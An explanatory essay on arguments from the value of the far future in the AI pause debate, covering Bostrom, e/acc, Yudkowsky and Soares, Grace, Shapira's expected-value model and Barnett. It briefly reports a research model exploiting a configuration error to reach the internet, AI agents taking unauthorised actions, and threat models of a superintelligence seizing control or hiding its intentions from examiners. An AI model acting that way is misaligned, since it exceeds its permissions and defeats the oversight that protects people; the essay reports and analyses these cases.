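# Appeals to Astronomical Stakes on Both Sides of the AI Pause Debate

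## The AI pause debate and the value of the far future

The AI pause debate is about whether governments and companies should slow or halt the development of the most capable AI systems. Most of the arguments concern the next few decades, such as those about jobs, medicine, competition with China, and the chance that AI kills everyone. Some people on both sides also argue that effects on the far future outweigh nearly everything else, because a civilisation that spread through space could last for billions of years and contain vastly more people than have ever lived. This claim is called astronomical stakes.

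People use the value of the far future to support opposite AI policies. Some accelerationists, who think AI should develop faster or at least without deliberate slowing, argue that AI is how humanity will reach the stars and that delay wastes what is out there. Some pause advocates, who want a slowdown or halt for the sake of safety, argue that AI could end humanity before it gets there. Both may picture the same future and value it equally. If so, their disagreement must come from the further premises each side needs to get from that value to a policy.

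### Expected value and the long run

Both appeals rely on expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A lottery ticket that pays £50 with a one-in-ten chance, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of £5. The same arithmetic works for lives. Suppose a charity can either save 1,000 people for certain or take a 1% chance of saving a million. The gamble saves 10,000 lives in expectation, compared with 1,000 for the safe option, so someone who goes by expected value would choose it despite its 99% chance of failure.

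If we replace the million with everyone who might live over the next billion years, an act that very slightly shifts the chance of a good future comes out as more important than one that certainly helps a great many people today. People disagree about whether anyone should follow the arithmetic when the numbers get this large.

An existential catastrophe is an event that causes human extinction or permanently destroys most of humanity's potential, and existential risk is the chance of one. A worldwide dictatorship that never ended could count, even though humanity would survive. A war that killed a billion people would not count if civilisation recovered.

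*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. A system that could out-think every scientist might cure ageing or design starships, but the same ability might make it impossible for people to stop it if it pursued goals that left no room for them.

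Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermists usually reason that future people matter as much as present ones, that there could be an enormous number of them, and that people today can affect how their lives go or whether they live at all. A longtermist need not favour a pause, and someone who fears dying in an AI catastrophe ten years from now has reason enough to support one without being a longtermist.

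### Bostrom's argument

The standard version of the appeal comes from *Astronomical Waste*, by the philosopher Bostrom (2003), which begins by observing that stars are shining on empty space and that an advanced civilisation could use their energy to support people living good lives. Each year that the energy goes unused, a year's worth of those lives is never lived.

He then put a number on the loss. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxy groups to which the Milky Way belongs, and gave it roughly 10¹³ stars (ten trillion). On an estimate he borrowed from an earlier writer, a civilisation with advanced nanotechnology could get 10⁴² computer operations per second out of each star. A human brain performs something like 10¹⁷ operations per second, or fewer. If a simulated brain would have a mind and a life, the number of people whom the supercluster could support at any one time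 is the stars times the operations per star, divided by the operations per brain:

10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

If a lifetime is about a century, each century of delay means 10³⁸ lives lost. A century has about three billion seconds, so Bostrom rounds the loss per second to 10²⁹ lives.

Many readers will object to counting simulated people, so Bostrom repeated the calculation for biological humans. He assumed that an average star could support ten billion people, a little more than the Earth holds now. The supercluster then has room for 10²³ people, and each second of delay means the loss of more than 10¹³ (ten trillion) lives. The two estimates differ by a factor of 10¹⁶. This did not bother Bostrom, because his argument needs only that the number be huge.

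Up to this point his argument seems to favour going as fast as possible, and he admitted this. A utilitarian, who judges acts by the total well-being they produce, would conclude that bringing space colonisation forward by one second does more good than almost any charity could.

Humanity might also never colonise the stars, which would be a far greater loss than a delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, while nothing that people do today could realistically shift the date of colonisation by more than years or decades. A ten-year delay would lose a tiny fraction of the time available, and extinction would lose all of it. Bostrom wrote that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years. He didn't spell out the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. If the usable period lasts at least a billion years and value accrues evenly, one per cent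 of it is at least ten million years. He concluded that a utilitarian can replace the instruction to maximise expected utility with a simpler one, "Minimize existential risk!"

A loss of 10²⁹ lives per second is enormous in absolute terms but a tiny share of what is available. Paul Christiano estimated that share in a 2013 blog post, which Pablo and Leo summarise in *Astronomical waste*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki. The universe has existed for about ten billion years, so one shouldn't expect its resources to lose more than about one part in ten billion of their value per year, and observations seem to support this. On that figure, reducing risk by one percentage point would be worth a hundred million years of delay, ten times Bostrom's minimum. The estimate is a rough inference from the age of the universe, and it covers only physical decay. If something else went wrong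 during the delay, more value would be lost.

Bostrom's argument doesn't amount to advice to pause AI. He was writing about technology in general, and he ranked safety above speed. He didn't address the factual question of whether a pause would make an existential catastrophe less likely. An accelerationist can accept his whole argument and reply that a pause would make one more likely.

The argument also has moral premises. The future lives must be worth living, which Bostrom considered an undemanding assumption because most people think present lives are. Value must add up across people, so that a good life counts for no less when many others are also living well. Distant lives can't count for much less than present ones merely because they are distant, though he allowed some discounting. He set aside the possibility of infinite populations.

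Bostrom also considered the person-affecting view, on which outcomes matter through their effects on particular people, here mostly those already alive. On this view, extinction is bad because it cuts present lives short, and the trillions of people who would never exist have no claim. Someone who holds this view may still care about the cosmic future, because medicine might advance fast enough for some people now living to see it. Bostrom thought it overconfident to put the chance of the necessary breakthroughs below, say, 1%. Speed then matters to her, since she will die of old age if the technology comes late, but she has to weigh it against the danger of a catastrophe. A total utilitarian, who counts all possible future lives, should choose safety over speed whenever the two conflict. Bostrom therefore left room for an argument for hurrying, but it rests on the interests of people alive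 today, not on the 10²⁹ potential lives lost with each second of delay.

Bostrom used "astronomical waste" to mean the value lost when expansion is delayed, but the phrase's meaning has since drifted. Pablo and Leo note that writers who bring it up in support of longtermism typically mean the value lost through a failed or flawed expansion. Carl Shulman, for instance, used it in 2012 for what an asteroid would destroy if it wiped out humanity. Pablo and Leo suggest keeping "astronomical waste" for delay and using "astronomical stakes" for the larger loss. Confusing the two matters in the pause debate because the loss from delay is a reason to hurry, while the possibility of never expanding at all is a reason to take care.

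### What "pause" can mean

Proposed pauses range from days to decades and differ in what they would stop. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, uses "capability restraint" to mean the general ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it. He works at Anthropic, a leading AI company, but wrote the piece in a personal capacity.

The shortest pauses are those that companies have imposed on themselves. OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models in September 2026, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. According to the company's account in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage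 of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling that delay "very substantial".

However, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the six-week pretraining delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, given that the company's other research continues. He thinks the model slightly understates the effect. He expects more from a rule that Amodei wants in legislation, which would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. In the same modelling, this rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. These forecasts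 are very uncertain, but they show why the length of a pause is a poor guide to how much time it gains.

An open letter of March 2023 asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed it, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 would impose a pause with no fixed term. Under the House version, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, nobody could train or modify a system above a computing threshold of 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had its safety rules in place. The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence.

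In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a longer stop, of roughly ten years, that would work through hardware. Two of them explained to Nautilus that manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), have drafted a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times the upper limit to train. People could keep using existing AI. The halt would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, "potentially decades", and because it has no end date, it might never lift. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty doesn't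 yet exist.

Someone who says "I oppose a pause" may mean the treaty and be happy with a 60-day wait. Even a delay of decades under the treaty is tiny compared with the ten million years Bostrom would accept to reduce risk by one percentage point.

### The debate in late 2026

The argument intensified in September 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had just disclosed incidents in which their AI agents took unauthorised actions, and on 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, according to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*. That month, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower gains in capability. His sequel of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), still rejected stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposed a legal speed limit. The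 same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence may become, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). A day later, Lifland replied to Amodei that companies should pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. Nautilus reports that the United States and China have so far refused to slow AI through regulation, and the Trump administration has ruled out mandatory licensing before new models are released. Both versions of the Sanders–Casar bill went to committee, and Sanders intends to revive the bill when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

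The dispute has more than two camps. The accelerationists include the effective accelerationism movement (e/acc), whose members expect AI to bring medical advances and higher living standards. They overlap with a more nationalist "tech right" that wants America to stay ahead of China. Pause advocates range from MIRI's researchers to Sanders and some employees of the AI companies. One such employee, Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Amodei and Altman want limits but not a general halt.

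Other groups do not divide neatly into supporters and opponents of a pause. Effective altruists, whose movement began with a focus on global poverty, now often work on or fund AI safety and worry particularly about future generations. Right-wing populists such as Steve Bannon want AI to slow down and want China cut off from American AI technology. AI ethicists care most about the harm AI already does through biased systems or mass surveillance, and some of them regard talk of extinction as a distraction. Another school sees AI as a normal technology that is powerful but will lead to neither utopia nor doomsday.

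Many people in each of these groups never mention the cosmic future. Bannon and his allies talk about lost jobs, child safety and the power of the tech industry. Scher and colleagues argue for a halt because AI might kill everyone. They consider even a 10% chance of this unacceptable, and point out that nuclear regulators already impose strict rules against dangers hundreds of times less likely. Amodei begins his case for building AI with disease. His father died of an illness that became curable a few years later.

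## How accelerationists and pause advocates argue from the cosmic future

People who appeal to the cosmic future mostly write manifestos and blog posts, and they often leave premises unstated. Writing out their arguments as numbered steps shows that the two sides have more in common than a reader would guess from their tone.

Accelerationists make three claims that are easy to confuse: that delaying AI wastes value, that a delay might become permanent, and that the growth of intelligence is good in itself. The first two are expected-value arguments, because their force depends on how likely various outcomes are and how much is at stake in each. The third is about what makes a future good and doesn't depend on probabilities. One person may well hold all three.

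### Delay as lost value

In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a 5,200-word manifesto on what he calls techno-optimism. According to Jones (2023), in *Marc Andreessen just dropped a ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’*, he repeats the phrase "We believe" 113 times and describes AI as a philosopher's stone that can cure illnesses and stop pandemics. His case against slowing AI comes to this:

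1. AI will save many people who would otherwise die.
2. If AI comes later, some of those people will die waiting for it.
3. Preventing the AI that would have saved them is "a form of murder".
4. So nobody should slow AI down.

This argument is about people who are alive now or soon will be, and it would work just as well if humanity never left the Earth. Elsewhere, the manifesto presents space as an ambition. Andreessen thinks the world's population could easily reach 50 billion and then go far beyond that as people settle other planets. Fifty billion is about six times the present population, but Bostrom estimated that the Virgo Supercluster could hold two trillion times 50 billion biological humans.

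Calling a death for want of a cure "murder" doesn't settle whether to slow AI development, because AI might also kill people, and by the same standard a death from a reckless launch would presumably be murder too. Andreessen's conclusion follows only if fast development saves more people than it kills. Two people could agree with everything he writes about medicine and still disagree about whether to slow down if one puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a thousand and the other puts it at one in three.

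An accelerationist can also make this argument about future people, by counting those who would have lived if AI had made space settlement happen sooner. This is the loss Bostrom calls astronomical waste. He showed that it is much smaller than the loss from extinction, so it is a weak reason to hurry unless a pause does almost nothing for safety. Accelerationists have a stronger argument from the far future if they claim that a pause would never end.

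### Delay that never ends

Some longtermists worry that fear of AI could stop anyone from ever building it. Their reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. The future could contain an enormous amount of value, most of it beyond the Earth.
2. Humanity probably can't reach most of that value without advanced AI.
3. If humanity never builds advanced AI, it will stay on Earth until some natural disaster finishes it off.
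4. Never building advanced AI would therefore lose almost as much as going extinct now.
5. A pause makes it more likely that nobody ever builds it.
6. So a pause carries an existential risk of its own.

Suppose humanity gives up on advanced AI and lives on Earth for another 100,000 years, about as happily as today, until an asteroid or supervolcano wipes it out. Suppose also that this stagnant future achieves a billionth of the value that was possible, extinction this century achieves none, and a good future with AI achieves half. Stagnation is then better than extinction by a billionth of the possible value and worse than the good future by nearly half of it, a gap about 500 million times as large.

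The billionth is an invented figure and may be too high. Ten billion people living on Earth for 100,000 years would live 10¹⁵ years in total. If the supercluster held Bostrom's 10²³ biological humans for a billion years, they would live 10³². By these numbers, the stagnant future would contain about 10⁻¹⁷ of the possible years of life. Some readers will distrust this calculation because it makes a period far longer than recorded history count for almost nothing.

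The claim that humanity needs advanced AI to reach the stars is also open to doubt. Settlers would have to manage self-replicating probes, make planets habitable and govern societies light years apart. It is hard to imagine people doing all that unaided, but much narrower tools might be enough. AI could help engineers design a spacecraft without being an autonomous system that out-thinks them at everything, and a civilisation that went a thousand years without superintelligence would still make progress through ordinary science.

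Someone who accepts all six steps could still support a pause, because the conclusion is only that pausing carries a risk, and going ahead carries one too. They might favour a pause with a fixed end date, or want to pause work on the most dangerous systems while safety research and useful applications advance together.

A post on LessWrong, an online forum where people have argued about AI risk for many years, goes further. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, published on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's second essay, argues against pausing at all:

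1. Never developing superintelligence would be worse than the moderate existential risk of developing it.
2. Recent progress in AI has depended on a rapid rise in investment.
3. A pause would break the momentum, and investors would be hard to win back.
4. So a pause would probably turn into an AI winter, a long period in which money and interest dry up.
5. Humanity may never have a better chance than it has now.
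6. So it should go ahead.

The economic part of this argument begins with the scaling hypothesis, which holds that AI improves mainly because developers use more computing power. They can get more of it because computing becomes cheaper, a long-run trend known as Moore's law, or because somebody spends more money. Spending can rise very fast, but it can also collapse, since it depends on debt prices and market sentiment. On wolajacy's account, AI's progress looks exponential only because investment has grown so quickly, and after a pause only Moore's law would still drive it.

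If this is right, a pause could last far longer than anyone intended, even after the government lifted every restriction. But an AI winter need not be permanent. AI research has recovered from funding collapses before, and computing would keep getting cheaper, so much smaller companies could eventually afford a training run that only a giant company can afford today. To show that AI development would end permanently, the argument needs a further reason why nobody would try again once trying was cheap.

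The argument does have the right form, though, and an example shows when it would succeed. Suppose that building superintelligence now has a 20% chance of causing extinction, and that a pause would give researchers time to halve this to 10%. If development is certain to resume, the pause raises the chance of a good future from 80% to 90%. If there is a 20% chance that development never resumes, the pause instead lowers the chance of a good future to 72% (0.8 × 0.9), and humanity would do better to go ahead. With these numbers, the pause is worth having only if its chance of becoming permanent is below about 11%. So an accelerationist who thinks a permanent halt is unlikely, but not very unlikely, can accept that AI is dangerous and that a pause would make it safer, and still oppose the pause.

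### Intelligence as an end in itself

Effective accelerationists have another argument, which starts from thermodynamics. They set it out in 2022 in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of bullet points on the newsletter of Beff, a pseudonymous founder of the movement. Much simplified, it runs:

1. Matter tends to rearrange itself so as to capture free energy (energy that can do work) and turn it into entropy, and the universe favours futures in which it does more of this.
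2. Life, intelligence and capitalism are all ways of doing it, and each has helped civilisation to grow.
3. Most free energy lies beyond the solar system, and intelligence will need non-biological bodies to spread to the stars.
4. People should follow this "will of the universe".
5. Central control gets in the way, because adaptation depends on variety and competition.
6. So people should speed up AI and let markets find uses for it.

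The e/acc writers take their physics from Jeremy England's work on dissipative adaptation, the process by which matter reorganises itself to draw energy from its surroundings. They treat evolution as a special case of this process, since organisms that copy themselves use up more energy than organisms that don't. Intelligence helps organisms spot patterns that lead them to resources. Companies and states compete for resources in much the same way, so the e/acc writers regard capitalism as a form of intelligence too.

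The moral argument depends entirely on the instruction to follow the will of the universe, which physics cannot justify, because a tendency may be real without being good. A reader commenting on the notes gave the example of a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that the nutrients in her body return to the ecosystem. The doctor may be right about what happens to the nutrients, but the woman still needs treatment. It is also unclear why something the universe favours so strongly should need help from venture capitalists, or how regulators could obstruct it.

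The case against central control has a different weakness. The e/acc writers cite Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, according to which a population's average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more among its members. Variety helps because the failures die out while the successes multiply. But if one company's experiment killed everyone, no successes would be left to multiply. The theorem may be a good reason to let many firms try out ways of using AI in hospitals, but it doesn't justify letting them run experiments that could kill everyone.

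Some passages in the notes are closer to the worry about a permanent halt. The e/acc writers predict that life must find energy beyond the solar system to last, and that trying to hold civilisation in its present state would end in catastrophe. Someone who goes by expected value can ask how likely these predictions are to be true. The appeal to the will of the universe does not depend on such estimates. It would justify acceleration however great the danger to humans, because e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". If AI replaced humanity and filled the galaxy with thought, that would count as a success.

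One could turn this into an expected-value argument by aiming to maximise the amount of intelligence in the universe. But Bostrom's ranking of safety above speed would then apply to the survival of intelligence of any kind. On this view, a pause would be very valuable if it prevented a war fatal to people and computers alike, but worthless or even harmful if it only stopped AI from replacing humanity.

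The e/acc writers do care what the successors would be like. They expect consciousness to emerge once intelligence is large and complex enough, and they tell readers not to worry about "zombie" intelligences, which would think without experiencing anything, because conscious ones would out-compete them. They call the wish to keep the future human anthropocentric, and they expect posterity to regard it much as we now regard the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth.

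### A universe without joy

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI want AI development to stop, and they anticipate the charge that they are putting today's minds ahead of tomorrow's. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, came out in September 2025. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, list Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon among its admirers (So8res is Soares's username). The title alone is enough for a reader who has no interest in other galaxies. The cosmic argument comes in the online supplement, on a page called *Losing the Future*:

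1. Life from Earth could reach as many as a few billion galaxies.
2. Those galaxies will probably contain happiness only if whoever controls them wants it there.
3. If anyone builds superintelligence on the current path, it will take control and kill everyone.
4. It probably won't want happiness to exist.
5. So humanity should change course.

Because the universe is expanding and nothing travels faster than light, we could reach at most a few billion galaxies. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a region of the sky ten thousand years from now in which machines have enclosed every star to collect its energy, and nobody anywhere is happy about it.

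Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that happiness would arise by accident, because a mind can probably function without it. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, chose moves by how likely they were to lead to a win, and a capacity for pleasure and pain would not have made it play better. They also recall that many AI enthusiasts once insisted that the only realistic way to build AI was to copy a human brain neuron by neuron. Developers found other ways, and Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that AI will not need consciousness either.

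Developers train AI by gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers inside a model in small steps so that it does better at its training tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no reason to expect this to produce a superintelligence that cares about others or values happiness for its own sake. If forced to give a number, they would put the chance that superintelligence ends up caring about consciousness at "significantly less than" 50%, and the chance that it cares about happy experiences lower still. They present this as a guess and say they wouldn't be shocked to be wrong.

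On this point Yudkowsky and Soares contradict the e/acc writers, who expect competition to favour conscious minds. Nobody can currently settle the disagreement, because researchers don't agree on what makes something conscious and neither side proposes an experiment that would help. But Yudkowsky and Soares have the easier position to defend, since they only have to show a serious chance of a universe without conscious minds, while the e/acc writers have to be right that competition will favour such minds.

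They also want more than happiness. They would consider it a tragedy, compared with what could have been, if AI filled the galaxies with copies of the smallest brain that can feel pleasure, each feeling as much of it as possible forever. They don't mind whether our descendants have two eyes or five, as long as those descendants care about one another and live full and varied lives. Fewer possible futures meet this standard, so a superintelligence is less likely to bring one about by chance.

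In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky recalls spending several years as an accelerationist before he realised that alignment, getting an AI to have the goals its makers intend, would not happen automatically. He and Soares would still think it "a great tragedy" if humanity never created minds smarter than its own. They share much of the horror of stagnation that drives wolajacy to the opposite policy, but they reject the choice between AI now and AI never because they believe that people could take the time to build it properly.

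In *The Problem*, a 2025 post, MIRI researchers ask that nobody build superintelligence at least until there is a scientific consensus that it wouldn't destroy humanity. One commenter objected that their overall case relies on AI capabilities rising very fast. If the rise is more gradual, developers will have more chances to notice and correct mistakes, and the case for stopping altogether is weaker.

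### Whether development would start again

The AI researcher Katja Grace is more worried about stopping too late than about stopping for too long. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, a set of quickly written points from 10 November, takes issue with people who fear that governments will regulate AI too much or in the wrong way. Her first two points fit together like this:

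1. If governments regulate AI too little, the result could be a catastrophe.
2. If they regulate it too much, or clumsily, the usual result is that it arrives later than it could have.
3. If development stopped altogether, people would almost certainly start it again before very long.
4. So the stakes of overregulation are "minuscule" compared with the stakes of underregulation.
5. So it is far more important to stop dangerous AI soon than to avoid stopping AI too much.

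The argument fails without the third step. If a halt could easily become permanent, the stakes of overregulation would be far from minuscule, because it might deprive humanity of nearly everything. Grace finds the fear of a permanent halt so strange that she wonders whether she is missing something. She compares those who hold it to a person on fire who doesn't want anyone to put out the flames, in case he can never get warm again. She argues that if AI is as wonderful as its supporters believe, people won't forget about it. She suspects that those who fear a permanent halt trust their own generation to act sensibly far more than they trust any later one.

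That is a good answer to someone who thinks humanity will lose interest, but a weaker one to wolajacy, who worries about money. Later generations could remember AI and want it badly, yet still fail to raise the capital. Governments might also refuse to lift a ban even if most people wanted it lifted. These are factual questions about how investors and institutions behave after a long pause, and the size of the universe has no bearing on them.

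Grace's comparison also depends on whose interests count. Suppose that a halt lasts forty years and then ends safely. That delay is tiny compared with a billion years, but most people who were over fifty when it began would die before it ended. If AI could have cured them, Andreessen would not call their deaths a minuscule loss. Someone with a person-affecting view might agree with him on this point even if she thought a permanent halt impossible.

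### Shared and disputed premises

Arguments from the cosmic future, whether for speed or for a pause, need three premises about the future, namely that it could be huge, that a present choice affects it, and that a particular option would make it better or worse. The table sets out these premises for the two accelerationist arguments about delay and for the pause advocates' argument. It leaves out e/acc's belief that the growth of intelligence is good in itself, because people who hold that belief may approve of a future that Yudkowsky and Soares would call a wasteland.

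| Premise | Delay wastes value | Delay may become permanent | A pause prevents catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A huge future | Life from Earth could spread through space and last for billions of years | The same | The same |
| A present choice that affects it | What people decide about AI now could change how that future goes | The same | The same |
| Direction of effect | A pause makes a good future start later | A pause makes a good future less likely, because development might never resume | A pause makes a good future more likely, because people would have time to make superintelligence safe |

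## What the number decides when both sides use it

A short calculation shows how much the size of the future still matters once accelerationists and pause advocates have both counted it.

### The comparison

Let V be the value of a good long-run future, p0 the probability of getting it if AI development goes ahead, and p1 the probability if there is a pause. If we assume for now that every other outcome is worth nothing, going ahead has an expected value of p0 × V.

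A pause has two costs. The good future starts later, so humanity loses some share of it, which we can call c. People alive today also lose something, because some of them will die or suffer while they wait for what AI could have given them. Call that loss L. A pause is then worth p1 × (1 − c) × V − L, and it is better than going ahead if and only if

p1 × (1 − c) × V − L > p0 × V

Dividing by V and rearranging gives

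p1 × (1 − c) − p0 > L ÷ V

V now appears only once, in the denominator, under L. As V grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, and for a large enough V the condition is that p1 × (1 − c) is greater than p0. Two people who agree that V is enormous therefore don't need to agree on its exact size.

V doesn't have to be very large by cosmic standards for this to happen. If V is 10²⁶ dollars, and a long delay means that all eight billion people now alive die, with each life valued at a million dollars, then L is 8 × 10¹⁵ dollars and L ÷ V is less than one in ten billion. A pause that improved the odds of a good future by one in a million, after allowing for c, would easily outweigh that loss. L can still be decisive for someone who sets V much lower, such as a person who cares mainly about people already alive.

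People in this debate often ask one another for their "P(doom)", the probability they give to an AI catastrophe. In this simple model it is 1 − p0, which on its own isn't enough to decide whether to pause. If it is 50% with or without a pause, a pause achieves nothing. If it is only 1% but a pause would halve it with little downside, the pause is worth having. A low P(doom) does limit what a pause can achieve, since p1 can't be higher than 100%.

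### Shapira's example

The pause advocate Liron Shapira published a calculation of this kind in response to people who say that pause advocates forget the benefits of good AI, or that stopping AI would itself be a catastrophe. He gave superintelligence a 50% chance of going well if it is built by 2034, which he considered generous, and a 70% chance if it is delayed to 2100, because researchers would have decades longer to learn how to control it.

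He valued success at 10²⁶ dollars, about the combined annual output of a trillion Earths. For the delay he subtracted 10²⁴ dollars, or 1%, to cover the billions of people who would die of cancer and old age in the meantime, along with other suffering that AI could have prevented. This one deduction does the job of both c and L. He set failure at minus 10¹⁸ dollars, for a trillion lost future lives at a million dollars each. Next to V that is so small that we can ignore it:

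Superintelligence in 2034: 0.5 × 10²⁶ = 5 × 10²⁵

Superintelligence in 2100: 0.7 × 0.99 × 10²⁶ ≈ 7 × 10²⁵

Waiting is better by a wide margin. Shapira's 1% is also a very high figure for the loss from a 66-year delay if one counts only lost cosmic resources. Christiano's rough figure of one part in ten billion per year would put that loss at less than one part in a hundred million.

But the verdict depends on the 70% estimate for p1. The break-even value of p1 is 0.5 ÷ 0.99, or about 50.5%, so a pause has to improve the odds by only about half a percentage point to be worthwhile. If p1 is 49%, waiting is worth 4.85 × 10²⁵ dollars, which is less than going ahead is worth. An accelerationist who thought a long pause would slightly lower the odds could change that one number and present the same calculation as a case against pausing.

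Making V ten billion times larger doesn't help either side:

| V in dollars | p1 | Value of going ahead | Value of waiting | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 70% | 5 × 10²⁵ | 6.93 × 10²⁵ | Waiting |
| 10²⁶ | 49% | 5 × 10²⁵ | 4.85 × 10²⁵ | Going ahead |
| 10³⁶ | 70% | 5 × 10³⁵ | 6.93 × 10³⁵ | Waiting |
| 10³⁶ | 49% | 5 × 10³⁵ | 4.85 × 10³⁵ | Going ahead |

Shapira himself remarked that V could be much higher without affecting the decision. This is equally true for someone who starts from 49%.

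The table keeps c at 1%, but if V is larger because the future lasts longer, a 66-year delay takes up a smaller share of it, and the break-even point moves from 50.5% towards 50%. Someone who put p1 at 50.2% would then switch from going ahead to waiting. This is unlikely to matter, since nobody can estimate p1 to within half a percentage point.

### The chance that a pause never ends

Shapira assumed that superintelligence would arrive in 2100 if it didn't arrive in 2034. This assumption leaves out one of the two objections he set out to answer, that stopping AI might itself be a disaster. That objection is serious by his own figures, because he valued a future without superintelligence at zero, which is 10²⁶ dollars worse than success and only 10¹⁸ dollars better than failure.

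Let n be the chance that a pause becomes permanent and forfeits V. The value of waiting falls to (1 − n) × p1 × (1 − c) × V, and if we ignore L, waiting is better only if

n < 1 − p0 ÷ (p1 × (1 − c))

With Shapira's numbers this threshold is 1 − 0.5 ÷ 0.693, or about 28%.

Something other than AI could also destroy civilisation between 2034 and 2100. A commenter put a similar point to Shapira, who doubted that it would change his conclusion. He is right if the risks are modest. With a 10% chance of such a disaster and a 10% chance of a permanent halt, waiting is still worth 5.6 × 10²⁵ dollars. If each chance is 20%, it is worth only 4.4 × 10²⁵, and going ahead is better. (This assumes that p1 doesn't already allow for these disasters, and that superintelligence in 2034 would have prevented them.)

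*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (Barnett, 2023) gives a probability of between 10% and 50% that society will impose long restrictions on advanced AI, but this range is not an estimate of n. It covers restrictions that hold AI back for more than ten years and have no fixed end date, "without necessarily lasting forever", and Barnett didn't find a permanent ban particularly plausible. A thirty-year halt that eventually ends would fit his description, and the loss from it belongs in c, where it makes almost no difference.

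Barnett gives reasons to expect a temporary pause to outlast its original term. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, which became part of a programme to close all its nuclear plants. An AI pause could also last longer than planned if companies had to prove that their systems were safe. He doubts that anyone could meet that standard within decades, because an AI might hide its intentions even under close examination. Some moratoriums end quickly, though, such as the one on recombinant DNA research in the 1970s.

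He also explains why a ban would be hard to sustain. The price of computing has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. Even if an international ban raised the cost of hardware by 1,000%, about a decade of progress could cancel the increase. Better algorithms would make training cheaper still. He thinks that holding AI back for more than a few decades would plausibly take a global police state. If so, a permanent halt requires such a state to arise and never fall or reverse its policy, and 28% looks like a high estimate of the chance that this happens.

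The threshold is far below 28% for someone more optimistic about AI. Shapira addressed his argument to anyone whose P(doom) is 5% or more, and he invited readers to add at least 20 percentage points to their own probability of success for the delay. A reader whose P(doom) is 5% can't add 20 points, because her probability of success is already 95%. If a pause halved her risk, p1 would be 97.5%, and with c at 1% she should oppose the pause once n exceeds about 1.6%. Even a pause that made superintelligence perfectly safe would not be worth a 5% chance of never building it to her.

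### Whether any reasonable inputs favour going ahead

Shapira concluded that no reasonable choice of numbers would change his verdict. The optimist with a 5% P(doom) is a counterexample, unless it is unreasonable to think that a pause has a 2% chance of becoming permanent. There are other ways to reach the opposite verdict.

The simplest argument against a pause is that it would not help. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) says that AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction and that delay would not meaningfully reduce the chance. He points out that planes, cars and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely and fixed what went wrong, and he expects the same of AI. If he is right and p1 equals p0, a pause has a downside and no benefit, so even a tiny value of c favours going ahead.

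Engineers can learn from a plane crash, but an extinction would leave nobody to learn from it. That is a good reason to doubt Barnett's estimate of p1, but it would be just as good a reason if the future were a thousand times smaller.

Barnett also questions the assumption that a catastrophe would forfeit V. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave nothing behind that could settle the galaxy, but an AI that killed everyone would presumably still exist and could itself build an immense civilisation that spread through space. He calls this a "catastrophe of replacement", which would still be terrible for the eight billion people who died.

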